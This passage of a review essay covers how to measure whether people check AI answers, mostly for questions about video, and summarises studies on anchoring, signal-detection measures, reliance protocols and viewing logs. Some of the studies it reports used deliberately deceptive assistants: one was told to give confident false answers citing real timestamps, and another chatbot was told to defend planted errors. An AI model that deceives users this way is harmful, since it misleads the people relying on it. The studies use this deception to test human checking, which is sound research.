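If 5 percent of the AI's answers are wrong, or one in 20, users learn that checking rarely turns up an error. The study also measures error detection poorly, because each participant sees only one error and can therefore only score 0 or 100 percent. If the errors fall at random instead of exactly once per person, about 36 percent of users will see none. Even a user who counts carefully can't estimate the error rate well, since one error in 20 answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 25 percent (the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval).

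If 25 percent of the AI's 20 answers are wrong, the user comes to expect a mistake every few answers, so checking is worth some effort, and a user who accepts everything gets five verdicts wrong. If 70 percent are wrong, the sensible default is to reject. A user who rejects every answer without watching a single clip gets 14 verdicts right and detects every error. High detection in a study with that error rate does not mean that people would catch the rare errors of a good product.

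Without feedback, users can judge how often the model is wrong only from the errors they notice. If the model gets five of 20 questions wrong (25 percent) and a user notices only two of those errors, the user will think it is wrong 10 percent of the time and will probably check its answers less.

The order of the errors changes the error rate a user has seen partway through, even when all users see the same 20 answers by the end. If four of the five errors come in the first ten trials, the user will have seen the model fail 40 percent of the time by the halfway point, compared with 10 percent if four come in the last ten.

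### What users see first

Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested such a difference in order with cooking videos in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021). Their system, which was not a VLM, recognised 35 labels, such as "wash" and "carrot", and sorted 30 videos by whether they matched a search. Participants could watch any of the videos and had to decide whether the kitchen staff followed nine rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

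Four of the rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. The ninth rule, that employees wash their hands on entering the kitchen, was an attention check. It sounds true to anyone who hasn't watched the videos, but the staff did not always do it. The researchers recruited 116 students and excluded the six who failed this check. Of the other 110, 57 saw the system's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which marked the relevant video segments and showed what the system had detected there.

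Participants who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes in judging the rules than those who saw its strengths first, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation (F(1,106) = 6.55, p < 0.05). They also underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Those who saw the strengths first estimated this more accurately and reported using the explanations more. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes in either group. They made people more confident about predicting the system's output, but people were right only about 60 percent of the time with or without them, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

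Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led people to rely on the system too much. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only how often participants' final verdict on a rule was wrong, not how often they accepted a particular wrong result. Tiredness could also have played a part, because people who saw the system's strengths first reached the difficult rules near the end of a task of about 20 minutes, while those who saw its weaknesses first met them fresh. No group saw a mixed order, so the experiment can't show whether early strengths raised the number of mistakes or early weaknesses lowered it. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

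A larger test on still images found a much smaller effect. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) showed people blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the face a model had found. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and 60 percent of the boxes were correct. For one group, the model improved from 40 percent correct in the first half to 80 percent in the second. For another it declined from 80 to 40 percent, and for a third it stayed at 60 percent.

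The order barely affected the accuracy of participants' own placements or their ratings of the model. The one clear effect was on difficult images where the model's box was wrong. On these images, the final placement overlapped the model's box by 19 percent on average for people who saw most of the errors early, and by 24 percent for the other two groups.

The second experiment, with 354 people, accounted for tiredness by giving everyone the same final task. In the first session, the model was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told participants that they had updated the model, and all three groups judged the same 40 images in the same order. Agreement with the model no longer differed reliably between the groups. People may have reset their expectations because they believed the model was new, and they might not do so if they aren't told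 about a change.

Both results can be right because the tasks differed. With the photographs, everything needed to judge the box was already on the screen, so participants had little reason to rely on a general impression of the model. In the kitchen task, participants had to open and watch videos to check the system, so trusting it saved them real work. Someone with a question about a long recording is in much the same position, so the kitchen result is probably the better guide for video, despite its smaller sample.

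In the kitchen task, most searches returned few matches and many non-matches, so participants could more easily catch the system reporting an action that never happened than find one it had missed. Nourani and colleagues expected that participants overlooked many of the missed actions. A study should therefore balance false reports with omissions, and right answers with wrong ones, at each stage of the session. Giving each participant a different random order keeps any one sequence from determining the result, and a final block that is the same for everyone shows whether early experience has a lasting effect.

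A product's designer can't control which errors users meet after the first few minutes. Nourani and colleagues suggest a guided introduction that mostly shows what the system does well, with an occasional error and an explanation of why it happened. They did not test whether this helps users both learn the system's strengths and catch its mistakes.

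## Measuring whether trust follows reliability

To test such an introduction, researchers would need to measure both how many of the model's right answers each user accepts and how many of its wrong answers they reject. If the introduction only made people readier to accept answers, they would accept more of the right ones but reject fewer of the wrong ones. A single overall score could then rise or fall depending on how many right and wrong answers the study included.

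### The four outcomes of a verdict

A user who accepts or rejects an answer produces one of four outcomes.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| The user rejects | Under-reliance | Error caught |

The error detection rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the user catches. Decision accuracy is the share of all the user's verdicts that are correct, counting both right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. In studies where users give their own answer after rejecting the model's, decision accuracy usually means the share of final answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the user separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers in general.

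Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user judges all of them through interface A or interface B.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Decision accuracy | 70% | 77% |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 25% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0.67 | 0.61 |

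Interface B has the higher decision accuracy, although its user misses three-quarters of the errors. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so the 12 extra right answers that B's user accepts outweigh the five extra errors. For the same reason, someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would have a decision accuracy of 80 percent, higher than with either interface, without catching any errors.

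If the model were right only half the time and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, decision accuracy would be 62.5 percent with A and 57.5 percent with B. At these acceptance rates, B gives higher accuracy only if the model is right more than 62.5 percent of the time. So when a study raises the share of wrong answers to get enough errors, the interface that scores best in the study may not be the one that would score best in the product.

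Decision accuracy also gives equal weight to missed errors and needless rejections of right answers. B's user makes 12 fewer needless rejections than A's but misses five more errors, so A is the better choice if a missed error is more than 2.4 times as bad as a needless rejection. Someone looking for a scene in holiday footage might not mind a few missed errors, but an investigator reviewing footage of an accident would.

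*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Over-reliance needs to be reported together with under-reliance, because a person who rejected all advice, including correct advice, would show no over-reliance.

### Separating skill from readiness to accept

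The usual measure of discrimination is d' (pronounced "d prime"):

d' = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z gives the point on the standard bell curve that has a given share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0, while z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(90%) about 1.28. For A, d' is 0.67 − 0 = 0.67, and for B it is 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61. A d' of 0 means that the user accepts wrong answers as often as right ones.

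The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right. The theory also assumes that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the curve for right answers centred higher. The user accepts every answer whose impression is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the user accept more right answers and more wrong ones, but it doesn't change d', the distance between the centres of the two curves.

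If A's user lowered their threshold until they accepted 90 percent of the right answers, the theory predicts that they would also accept about 73 percent of the wrong ones, or 14.6 out of 20. B's user accepted 15. B therefore made the user more willing to accept answers but hardly changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The small drop in d' could be noise, because with 100 verdicts each value has a standard error of more than 0.3.

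The criterion c measures the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines c as minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is −0.34 for A and −0.98 for B. A negative value means the user leans towards accepting.

People can also lean towards rejecting an AI's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and judging headlines. In one dataset, 304 people judged whether videos were deepfakes and could revise their judgement after seeing a model's estimate, but none of the datasets involved answering questions about a video's content. In the pooled data, when people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched in 34 percent of cases where the AI was right and kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about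 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people discriminated weakly between right and wrong AI answers and leaned towards rejecting both. They ended up right in roughly 52 percent of the disagreements. Always switching would have made them right in 62 percent, so an interface that merely encouraged acceptance would have raised their decision accuracy.

In small studies, d' needs a correction because z is infinite at 0 and 100 percent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, a 2026 paper on whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each number of trials. But this correction can make users seem to tell right answers from wrong ones when they don't. A user who accepts all 80 right answers and all 20 wrong ones gets corrected rates of 99.4 and 97.6 percent, and a d' of about 0.52. That is nearly as high as B's,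 although the user did not check anything. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same user would get 0.

### Answering before the model does

Someone who accepts a model's wrong answer may already have believed it, so acceptance alone does not show that the model misled them. For example, they may already have thought that the lamp came on before the notebook opened. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use a two-step protocol in which participants answer alone, then see the AI's answer and give a final one. If every question has two possible answers, there are eight possible sequences of these three answers.

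| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Relative AI reliance, as a success |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Relative AI reliance, as a failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Relative self-reliance, as a success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Relative self-reliance, as a failure |
| Right | Right | Right | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Neither |
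| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Neither |

The two measures are:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues leave out sequences where the person and the AI agree at the start, because a matching final answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. With open-ended questions about a video, the person and the AI can also both be wrong in different ways, and neither formula counts those cases.

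The researchers tried the measures with 200 people and kept 199 of them. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier that was wrong on eight of them. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
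| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

People in the advice-only group mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. They followed right advice 29.6 percent of the time (the RAIR) and wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time (an RSR of 71.9 percent). Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates suggest otherwise. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the two-step protocol to advice from language models, divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means that people don't distinguish between them. For Schemmer and colleagues' data, the ratio is 1.05 without highlights and 1.27 with them. The highlights may have helped a little, although the evidence for a rise in RAIR was borderline (p = 0.05).

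Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use the two-step protocol, but it suits video less well. Participants have to watch the clip to give a serious first answer, which many users hope to avoid by asking a model. The protocol therefore measures whether people defer to the model after watching the clip, but not whether they would have watched it otherwise.

Committing to an answer may also make people less willing to change it. Berger and colleagues simulated asking a second person who had seen neither the first person's answer nor the AI's. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71 percent of the time, while only 34 percent of people who had already answered switched to the AI's answer. But the people who had already answered had all got the case wrong once, so commitment may explain only part of the gap.

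The main test of a video interface should show the model's answer first, as the product would. A separate group can answer from the clip without the model, which gives an average baseline but not one for each person.

### How many wrong answers each person needs

Suppose one user catches ten of 20 wrong answers with interface A, and another catches five of 20 with interface B. The 95 percent Wilson confidence intervals, which are more reliable in small samples than the normal approximation, run from 30 to 70 percent for A and from 11 to 47 percent for B. The intervals overlap, so one user's results with each interface could not establish that A is better.

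| Wrong answers shown | Caught | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 15–85% |
| 10 | 5 | 24–76% |
| 20 | 10 | 30–70% |
| 50 | 25 | 37–63% |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60% |

Twenty wrong answers per person is a reasonable minimum for describing individuals, and even that many can only distinguish people who catch most errors from people who catch few. Measuring the share of errors one person catches to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong answers. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, that person would have to judge about 500 answers.

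Comparing two interfaces takes fewer wrong answers per person than measuring one person's detection rate, because the comparison averages over people. Suppose 40 people use an interface and their true detection rates average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people. The margin of error on the group's average is about 15 points if each person sees one wrong answer, nine if each sees five, and seven if each sees 20. With 80 people and five wrong answers each, the margin falls to about six points. Five to ten wrong answers per person are therefore usually enough to compare groups, and beyond that, adding participants helps more than adding trials.

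Forty people who each judge five wrong answers give 200 verdicts, but researchers should not analyse these as independent. Doing so would shrink the margin of error from nine points to seven by ignoring that some people are more careful than others. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) found that rates calculated for each user varied widely because some users had very few relevant trials. They tested their pooled results with a clustered bootstrap, which typically redraws whole participants at random many times so that each person's verdicts stay together. The wrong answers should also vary between participants, because results based on the same five errors may not apply to others.

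The relative measures need even more trials. In the hotel study, participants were right about 55 percent of the time on their own, so each person had only about four cases for RSR, from the eight reviews with wrong advice, and about four for RAIR, from the eight with right advice. If viewers of short clips are right 90 percent of the time on their own and the model gives 80 right and 20 wrong answers, each person has about 18 cases for RSR but only about eight for RAIR.

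### Trust ratings, confidence and logs

Researchers have several ways to find out what users believe about the model, beyond which answers they accept.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | General attitude to the system | Which answers the user believed |
| Single rating | Overall impression at one moment | How the impression changed |
| Repeated ratings | How trust moves after successes and failures | How people behave when nobody asks them to rate |
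| Confidence in one's own answer | How sure the user is of this decision | Whether the certainty comes from the model or the clip |
| Logged behaviour | What the user did before deciding | Why they did it |

Two trust questionnaires have fairly good support. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale for current AI and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was. But trust scores can reflect more than reliability. One of the four statements in the hotel study was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which has little to do with whether a review is fake. Average trust was almost the same in both groups of that study, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the possible rise in RAIR.

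People's reports of their own reliance also match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between self-reported reliance and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so the reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, but this correlation does not show whether scepticism led them to check or checking made them sceptical.

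The mismatch arises partly because people rely on AI for reasons other than trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and exploring what a system can do. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because asking a person was socially harder.

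A single rating such as the TrustMeter is quick, but a user who gives a score of 70 out of 100 does not necessarily expect 70 percent of answers to be right. The rating also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* describes the view that they are separate, so a person can have high levels of both. A user who expects the model to be right but still replays every important moment would fit this view. The survey finds few empirical tests of it.

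Asking users how many of the next 20 answers they expect to be right would be more informative. If they guess 18 and the model gets 15 right, they have overestimated its accuracy by 15 percentage points. But one close guess may be luck. To learn whether trust follows reliability, researchers have to change the reliability, for example from 90 percent in one block of questions to 60 percent in another, and see whether the guesses change with it.

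Repeated ratings can show such changes. Srinivasan and Thomason had each participant solve 30 problems, each in two steps, with advice from a simulated AI. After each problem, participants saw the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. The doctors in the study diagnosed patients from written symptoms. They accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

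Across the study's three settings, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These figures are much higher than 0.425 partly because the researchers averaged all decisions made at each trust level before calculating the correlation, which removes most of the differences between individual decisions. The averages also combine decisions from different people, and trusting participants supplied more of the high-trust decisions, so the pattern does not prove that a person's decisions change with their own trust. As in the calorie study, participants also saw the correct answers, which ordinary users don't.

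A user's confidence in their own verdict is different from their trust in the model. Someone who has just replayed the clip may be certain of a verdict and have no faith in the model. Confidence is useful if it is higher for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones. To check this, researchers can compare the share of correct verdicts held with high confidence to the share of incorrect verdicts held with high confidence, using several cut-offs for "high". *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) does this for its subjects. If the shares are equal at every cut-off, confidence doesn't help distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

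Researchers can log what people do instead of asking them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people who worked on three text tasks with a chatbot. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's summary of an article and 20 in its suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen, and instructed the chatbot to defend these errors. They measured over-reliance in these two tasks by the share of planted errors that ended up in the participant's final text. This share can underestimate over-reliance, because a person may leave out a false detail just to keep a summary short. In the third task, participants ranked survival items, and the researchers measured over-reliance by how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.

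The researchers then grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity and compared the groups' over-reliance scores. On the trip task, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while low scorers did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. Low scorers also tended to read through the task before turning to the chatbot. On the survival-ranking task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item, while low scorers read its answer once and finished on their own.

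These are correlations from a search through many possible patterns. Of 154 groups of activity, 54 passed the researchers' checks and 18 were clearly linked to high or low over-reliance. Each stretch of activity was given the participant's score for the whole task, so the logs do not show what someone did when they met a particular error. Srinivasan and Thomason could not accurately predict moments of high or low trust from features of the interaction alone.

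One of the patterns Liu and colleagues describe shows why time spent is an unreliable sign of care. Nine people in the survival task paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, and then adopted the chatbot's answer anyway. Judged by time alone, they would have counted as careful users. A long pause in a video interface is just as ambiguous, so the log should also record whether the user played the part of the clip that answers the question.

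## Giving access to the video and recording whether people watch it

Møller and colleagues (2026) kept such a log in an experiment on answering questions about news clips. The 917 participants, crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom, each gave nine answers (8,253 in total). They could watch as much or as little of the clips as they liked, and about two-thirds could also ask an AI assistant that had already processed the clips.

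The clips covered the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympic Games and the implosion of the Titan submersible. Each participant took these topics in random order, one per round, with three questions in each round. Some participants got short clips (32 to 67 seconds) and others got long ones (88 seconds to just over three and a half minutes). Even the longest set of three clips runs for less than ten minutes.

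In the first condition, participants had only the clips. In the second, they also had a helpful assistant, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the third, the assistant was helpful for two rounds, but in round three the researchers instructed it to give false answers. When it was meant to help, between 84 and 97 percent of its replies were right, depending on the round and the clips. In the deceptive round, 8 percent were right for short clips and 10 percent for long ones. (This count treated a refusal or a vague reply as right.)

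### What people did before answering

For each question, the researchers identified the part of the clip that contains the answer. They counted that part as watched if the participant played more than half of it. They could also tell from the time of each action whether a participant watched before or after asking the assistant.

| Before answering, the participant | With an assistant | With clips only |
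|---|---|---|
| Watched the passage and never asked | 25.5% | 75.2% |
| Watched the passage, then asked | 9.4% | – |
| Asked, then watched the passage | 10.6% | – |
| Asked and opened no clip | 41.9% | – |
| Opened a clip but missed the passage | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Neither asked nor opened a clip | 5.5% | 17.1% |

Participants with an assistant had watched the passage for 45 percent of their answers, compared with 75 percent for those without one. They relied on the assistant more as the session went on. With the helpful assistant, the share of answers people gave after asking it and without opening a clip rose from 22 percent in round one to 42 percent in round three for short clips, and from 37 to 59 percent for long ones. Tiredness explains little of this, because people who had only the clips watched almost as much in the last round as in the first.

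Participants checked more often when the assistant was deceptive. In round three, they asked and then watched the passage for 7.9 percent of answers about short clips with the helpful assistant and 15.7 percent with the deceptive one. For long clips, the figures were 9.9 and 13.8 percent. The increase for short clips looks real, since the group with the deceptive assistant had checked only 8.8 percent of answers in round two. The increase for long clips is doubtful, because the group with the deceptive assistant had already checked 13.3 percent of answers in round one, when its assistant was still helpful. That group may have included more people who tend to check.

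Some people who went back to a long clip never reached the relevant part. In the deceptive round, participants got 450 answers about long clips and opened the clip after asking in 84 of those cases. In 22 of the 84, they missed the relevant part. With short clips, they missed it in 10 of 81 cases. The log doesn't record what they were looking for, but a person who opens a clip after getting an answer probably wants to check something.

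### Accuracy, time and confidence

The helpful assistant raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points when participants watched the passage and by 27 to 35 points when they did not. It also saved about 10 percent of the time on short clips and 25 percent on long ones. By round three, the saving on long clips had reached 37 percent. An interface that required people to watch all of the video would lose much of this saving.

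With the deceptive assistant and long clips, about 81 percent of answers were right when participants had watched the passage, but only 17 to 20 percent were right when they had not. The clips were available throughout, but participants had watched the passage for only 164 of the 450 answers in that round (36 percent), so their overall accuracy was roughly 40 to 42 percent.

Some participants slowed down with the deceptive assistant. On short clips, people using it took 1.5 percent longer than people with no assistant. On long clips, they still saved 24 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people using the helpful assistant. Møller and colleagues suggest that some participants doubted the answers and spent time checking them.

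Participants' confidence did not follow their accuracy, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. They were rating their own answers, not the assistant, so someone who watched the passage and ignored a false reply had good reason to give a 5. But more than half the answers about long clips in the deceptive round were wrong, so many people must have been confident in something false. A product that asks users how sure they are would therefore get little warning that their answers are wrong.

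### How far the result reaches

Participants chose whether to watch the video, so the gap of more than 60 points between watched and unwatched answers may exist partly because the people who watched were more careful or better informed. But the questions were about details such as a suspect's age, and even a careful person has no obvious way to correct a false age without seeing the clip. Most of the gap would probably remain if the researchers had randomly chosen who had to watch, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

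The false answers were also written to be unusually convincing. The researchers told the model to be confident and specific, never to hedge, and to refer to real images, people and timestamps from the clips while getting the facts wrong. It could change a number, move an event to another city, attribute a quote to the wrong person or swap cause and effect. In the example they gave the model, there were 500 protesters, but the false answer puts the number at about 1,200 and cites a moment in the video. Like the false claims that Sethuraman and colleagues had a model write, these answers may be harder to spot than a product's own mistakes.

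The assistant was mostly right in the first two rounds, which may have made people readier to believe it in round three, when about nine in ten of its replies were wrong. No ordinary product behaves like this, so the accuracy figures from round three don't predict how a typical user would do. Rounds one and two were closer to normal use, and the viewing records show that people left many answers unchecked even then.

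The kind of question also limits the result, because none of the 54 questions clearly depends on sight alone. The researchers published all of them with the expected answers. Judging by their wording, about 49 ask for a name, date, number, reason or other fact that somebody has to say or a caption has to show, such as the year of the Mona Lisa theft. Only about five could be answered from the pictures: which side of the Louvre the thieves entered from, which floor they robbed, how they got down, how people got in and out of the submersible, and how many bolts went round its door. A narrator may have stated those answers as well.

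This was therefore mostly a test of whether people would listen to a passage again. A user with a transcript could check many of these facts by searching for a word, but might trust a transcription error. A transcript would not show visual details, such as whether the lamp came on before the notebook opened. People might check purely visual answers more often, because a glance can be enough, or less often, because there is no text to search. Møller and colleagues' results don't show which.

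### Counting a passage as watched

Anyone who adapts this method has to decide what the log should count. One measure that fits the rule Møller and colleagues used is coverage:

coverage = seconds of the passage played at least once ÷ length of the passage in seconds

Suppose the answer lies between 1:10 and 1:22 in the video. A user plays 1:05 to 1:15, then jumps back and plays 1:13 to 1:18. The user has now played the part from 1:10 to 1:18, which is 8 of the answer's 12 seconds, or 67 percent. Adding the 5 seconds of the answer in each stretch would give 10 seconds, because it would count 1:13 to 1:15 twice.

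If playing half the passage counts as watching it, this user has watched it, but they missed the decisive word if it comes at 1:20. Another user might play only 1:16 to 1:21, which is 42 percent of the passage, and hear everything that matters, yet be counted as not having watched it. Narrow passages reduce both errors, and reporting the results at several thresholds would show whether the conclusion depends on the threshold chosen. Questions about the order of events need a separate passage for each event, and for a claim that something never happened, the passage is the whole clip.

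Studies of lecture videos have large logs but use them to answer different questions. Gritz (2025), in *From Formulas to Figures*, collected 8,180 sessions on 25 educational videos, in which users paused 40,012 times, rewound 15,308 times and skipped 34,350 times. That is almost five pauses and about four skips per session, so a log that stores only the total viewing time would lose most of what people did. So would a log that counts pauses and skips without storing where in the video each one happened.

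Rules for cleaning viewing data can remove the evidence that people checked the video. *Multimodal Non-Semantic Feature Fusion for Predicting Segment Access Frequency in Lecture Archives* (2025) dropped every viewing record shorter than a minute and kept only students who watched more than five minutes of a lecture. That makes sense for finding out which parts of a lecture students revisit. In a study of checking, the same rules would exclude a user who jumps to the right moment and watches for eight seconds, even though that is how the designer hoped people would check.

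A playback log also doesn't show whether anyone was watching. The interface can record whether the video was in a hidden tab, muted or playing at double speed, but not whether the viewer's attention drifted. Asking about a detail in the passage that the AI's answer leaves out, such as the colour of the notebook, would catch some of this inattention, but it would also make people watch more carefully than usual.

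### Making people watch first

If people skip the clip when they can, a designer could require them to watch it. Some recent studies required or instructed people to watch, but none compared people who had to watch with people who could choose, which a designer would need to know whether the requirement helps.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example, a company's review process for 15-second product ads made by generative models. A vision-language model compares each scene with catalogue photos and reports faults in the product, such as a wrong logo. Human reviewers accept or reject each reported fault and add any others they find. They can submit a review only after nearly all of the ad has played.

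Five reviewers judged 120 ads with the AI's findings on the screen. Two people, one from the original five and one new to the ads, then reviewed 60 of the ads with the findings hidden. The majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58 percent of scenes when the findings were visible, compared with an average of 26 percent for the two reviewers when the findings were hidden. The returning reviewer's rate fell from 57 percent with the findings visible to 19 percent two weeks later with them hidden.

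Playing the ad and taking time over it didn't lead people to mark as many faults as the AI's findings did. People without findings had a median review time of 2.9 minutes, against 4.1 for people with them. But even when they took 4.1 minutes or more, they marked only 35 percent of scenes, compared with 65 percent by the majority on the same ads.

It is less clear whether those extra marks were right. Reviewers accepted 75 percent of the AI's product findings, but only 46 percent of its findings were right on separate scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. Both figures can be true, because the AI flagged 70 percent of scenes in the 120 ads and 47 percent of the separate scenes, which suggests that the ads had more faults. Nobody labelled the 120 ads independently, so the study can't distinguish faults people would have missed from false findings they accepted.

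Compulsory playback also didn't keep one reviewer's attention steady. With findings hidden, the reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25 percent of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21 percent in the next 20 and 12 percent in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings visible, the same reviewer marked 61, 50 and 59 percent of scenes in those three groups, so the last ads were probably not much better than the first. This is one person's record from an exploratory analysis, but it is a reason not to assume that someone who played a whole video checked it carefully.

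A milder approach is to instruct people to watch the video. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, told 18 volunteers to watch each video in full before dividing it into segments and labelling those as normal or abnormal. Each person worked on five videos with segments suggested by a model and five without. The suggestions cut the time by 35 percent for 72 percent of the volunteers. The only answer key was the annotators' own majority view, so we can't tell from the time saved how many bad suggestions they accepted. The suggestions were already on the timeline when the annotators began, so they were visible during the first viewing.

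In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), 973 participants judged whether a person or an AI had made each clip. The clip looped while they decided, and the playback buttons did nothing. This design gives everyone the same chance to see the evidence, which helps in measuring how well people can judge a clip, but it can't measure whether they would have checked the video on their own.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for interventions that interrupt quick acceptance. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a common form in which people must make their own prediction before the AI's output appears. For video, that means watching first, as in the two-step protocol of Schemmer and colleagues. The results from other tasks are mixed. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such designs have reduced over-reliance, but people often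 found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. None of the study's three forcing designs reduced the bias that AI recommendations caused.

Forced viewing seems most defensible when clips are short and a missed error would have serious consequences, as with a 15-second ad that thousands of customers will see. Making people watch a full hour of footage removes the reason for asking a model.

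### What a check costs

A designer can instead make checking easier and let users decide whether to watch the video. Møller and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that ease of checking matters. In round three with the helpful assistant, participants watched the passage for 45 percent of answers about short clips and 30 percent of answers about long ones. A few extra minutes of footage seem to have discouraged many people from checking, though the long clips were different videos with different questions, so length may not explain the whole difference. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people rely on an AI more when its output is hard to check.

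*Counting the Bandages* (2026) treats checking as a trade between time spent and errors missed. A simple version with invented numbers shows how that works. Let t be the minutes a user spends checking an answer, q the share of answers that are wrong, L the minutes lost when an error slips through, and τ a measure of how slow checking is. The expected cost of an answer is then:

t + L × q × e^(−t/τ)

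The first term is the checking time. The second is the expected time lost to errors the check misses, which shrinks as t grows. If τ is one minute, each minute of checking catches 63 percent of the errors that remain. Their sum is lowest at t = τ × ln(Lq/τ), as long as q is above τ/L. Below that error rate, checking isn't worth the time. The table assumes that a missed error wastes 20 minutes.

| Wrong answers | τ | Best checking time | Errors that slip through per 100 answers |
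|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 seconds | 83 seconds | 5 |
| 10% | 60 seconds | 42 seconds | 5 |
| 5% | 60 seconds | None | 5 |
| 10% | 30 seconds | 42 seconds | 2.5 |
| 5% | 30 seconds | 21 seconds | 2.5 |

With τ at one minute, halving the model's error rate from 20 to 10 percent saves the user 41 seconds per answer, but the user misses just as many errors because they check less. Halving τ instead halves the number of missed errors. *Counting the Bandages* also predicts that easier verification reduces missed errors, while better accuracy mainly saves time as long as checking remains worthwhile. The paper doesn't test this prediction. It tests other parts of its theory, on AI reviewers rather than people.

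The formula also assumes that users know the error rate. If τ is one minute, someone who believes that 5 percent of answers are wrong when 10 percent are would not check at all, and would miss all ten errors in every 100 answers. Faster checking helps such a user only if it is fast enough to seem worthwhile at the error rate they expect. The smooth curve also fits video poorly, because a user may search for two minutes and learn nothing, then see the mistake within a second of reaching the right moment. Most of the time therefore goes to finding the passage.

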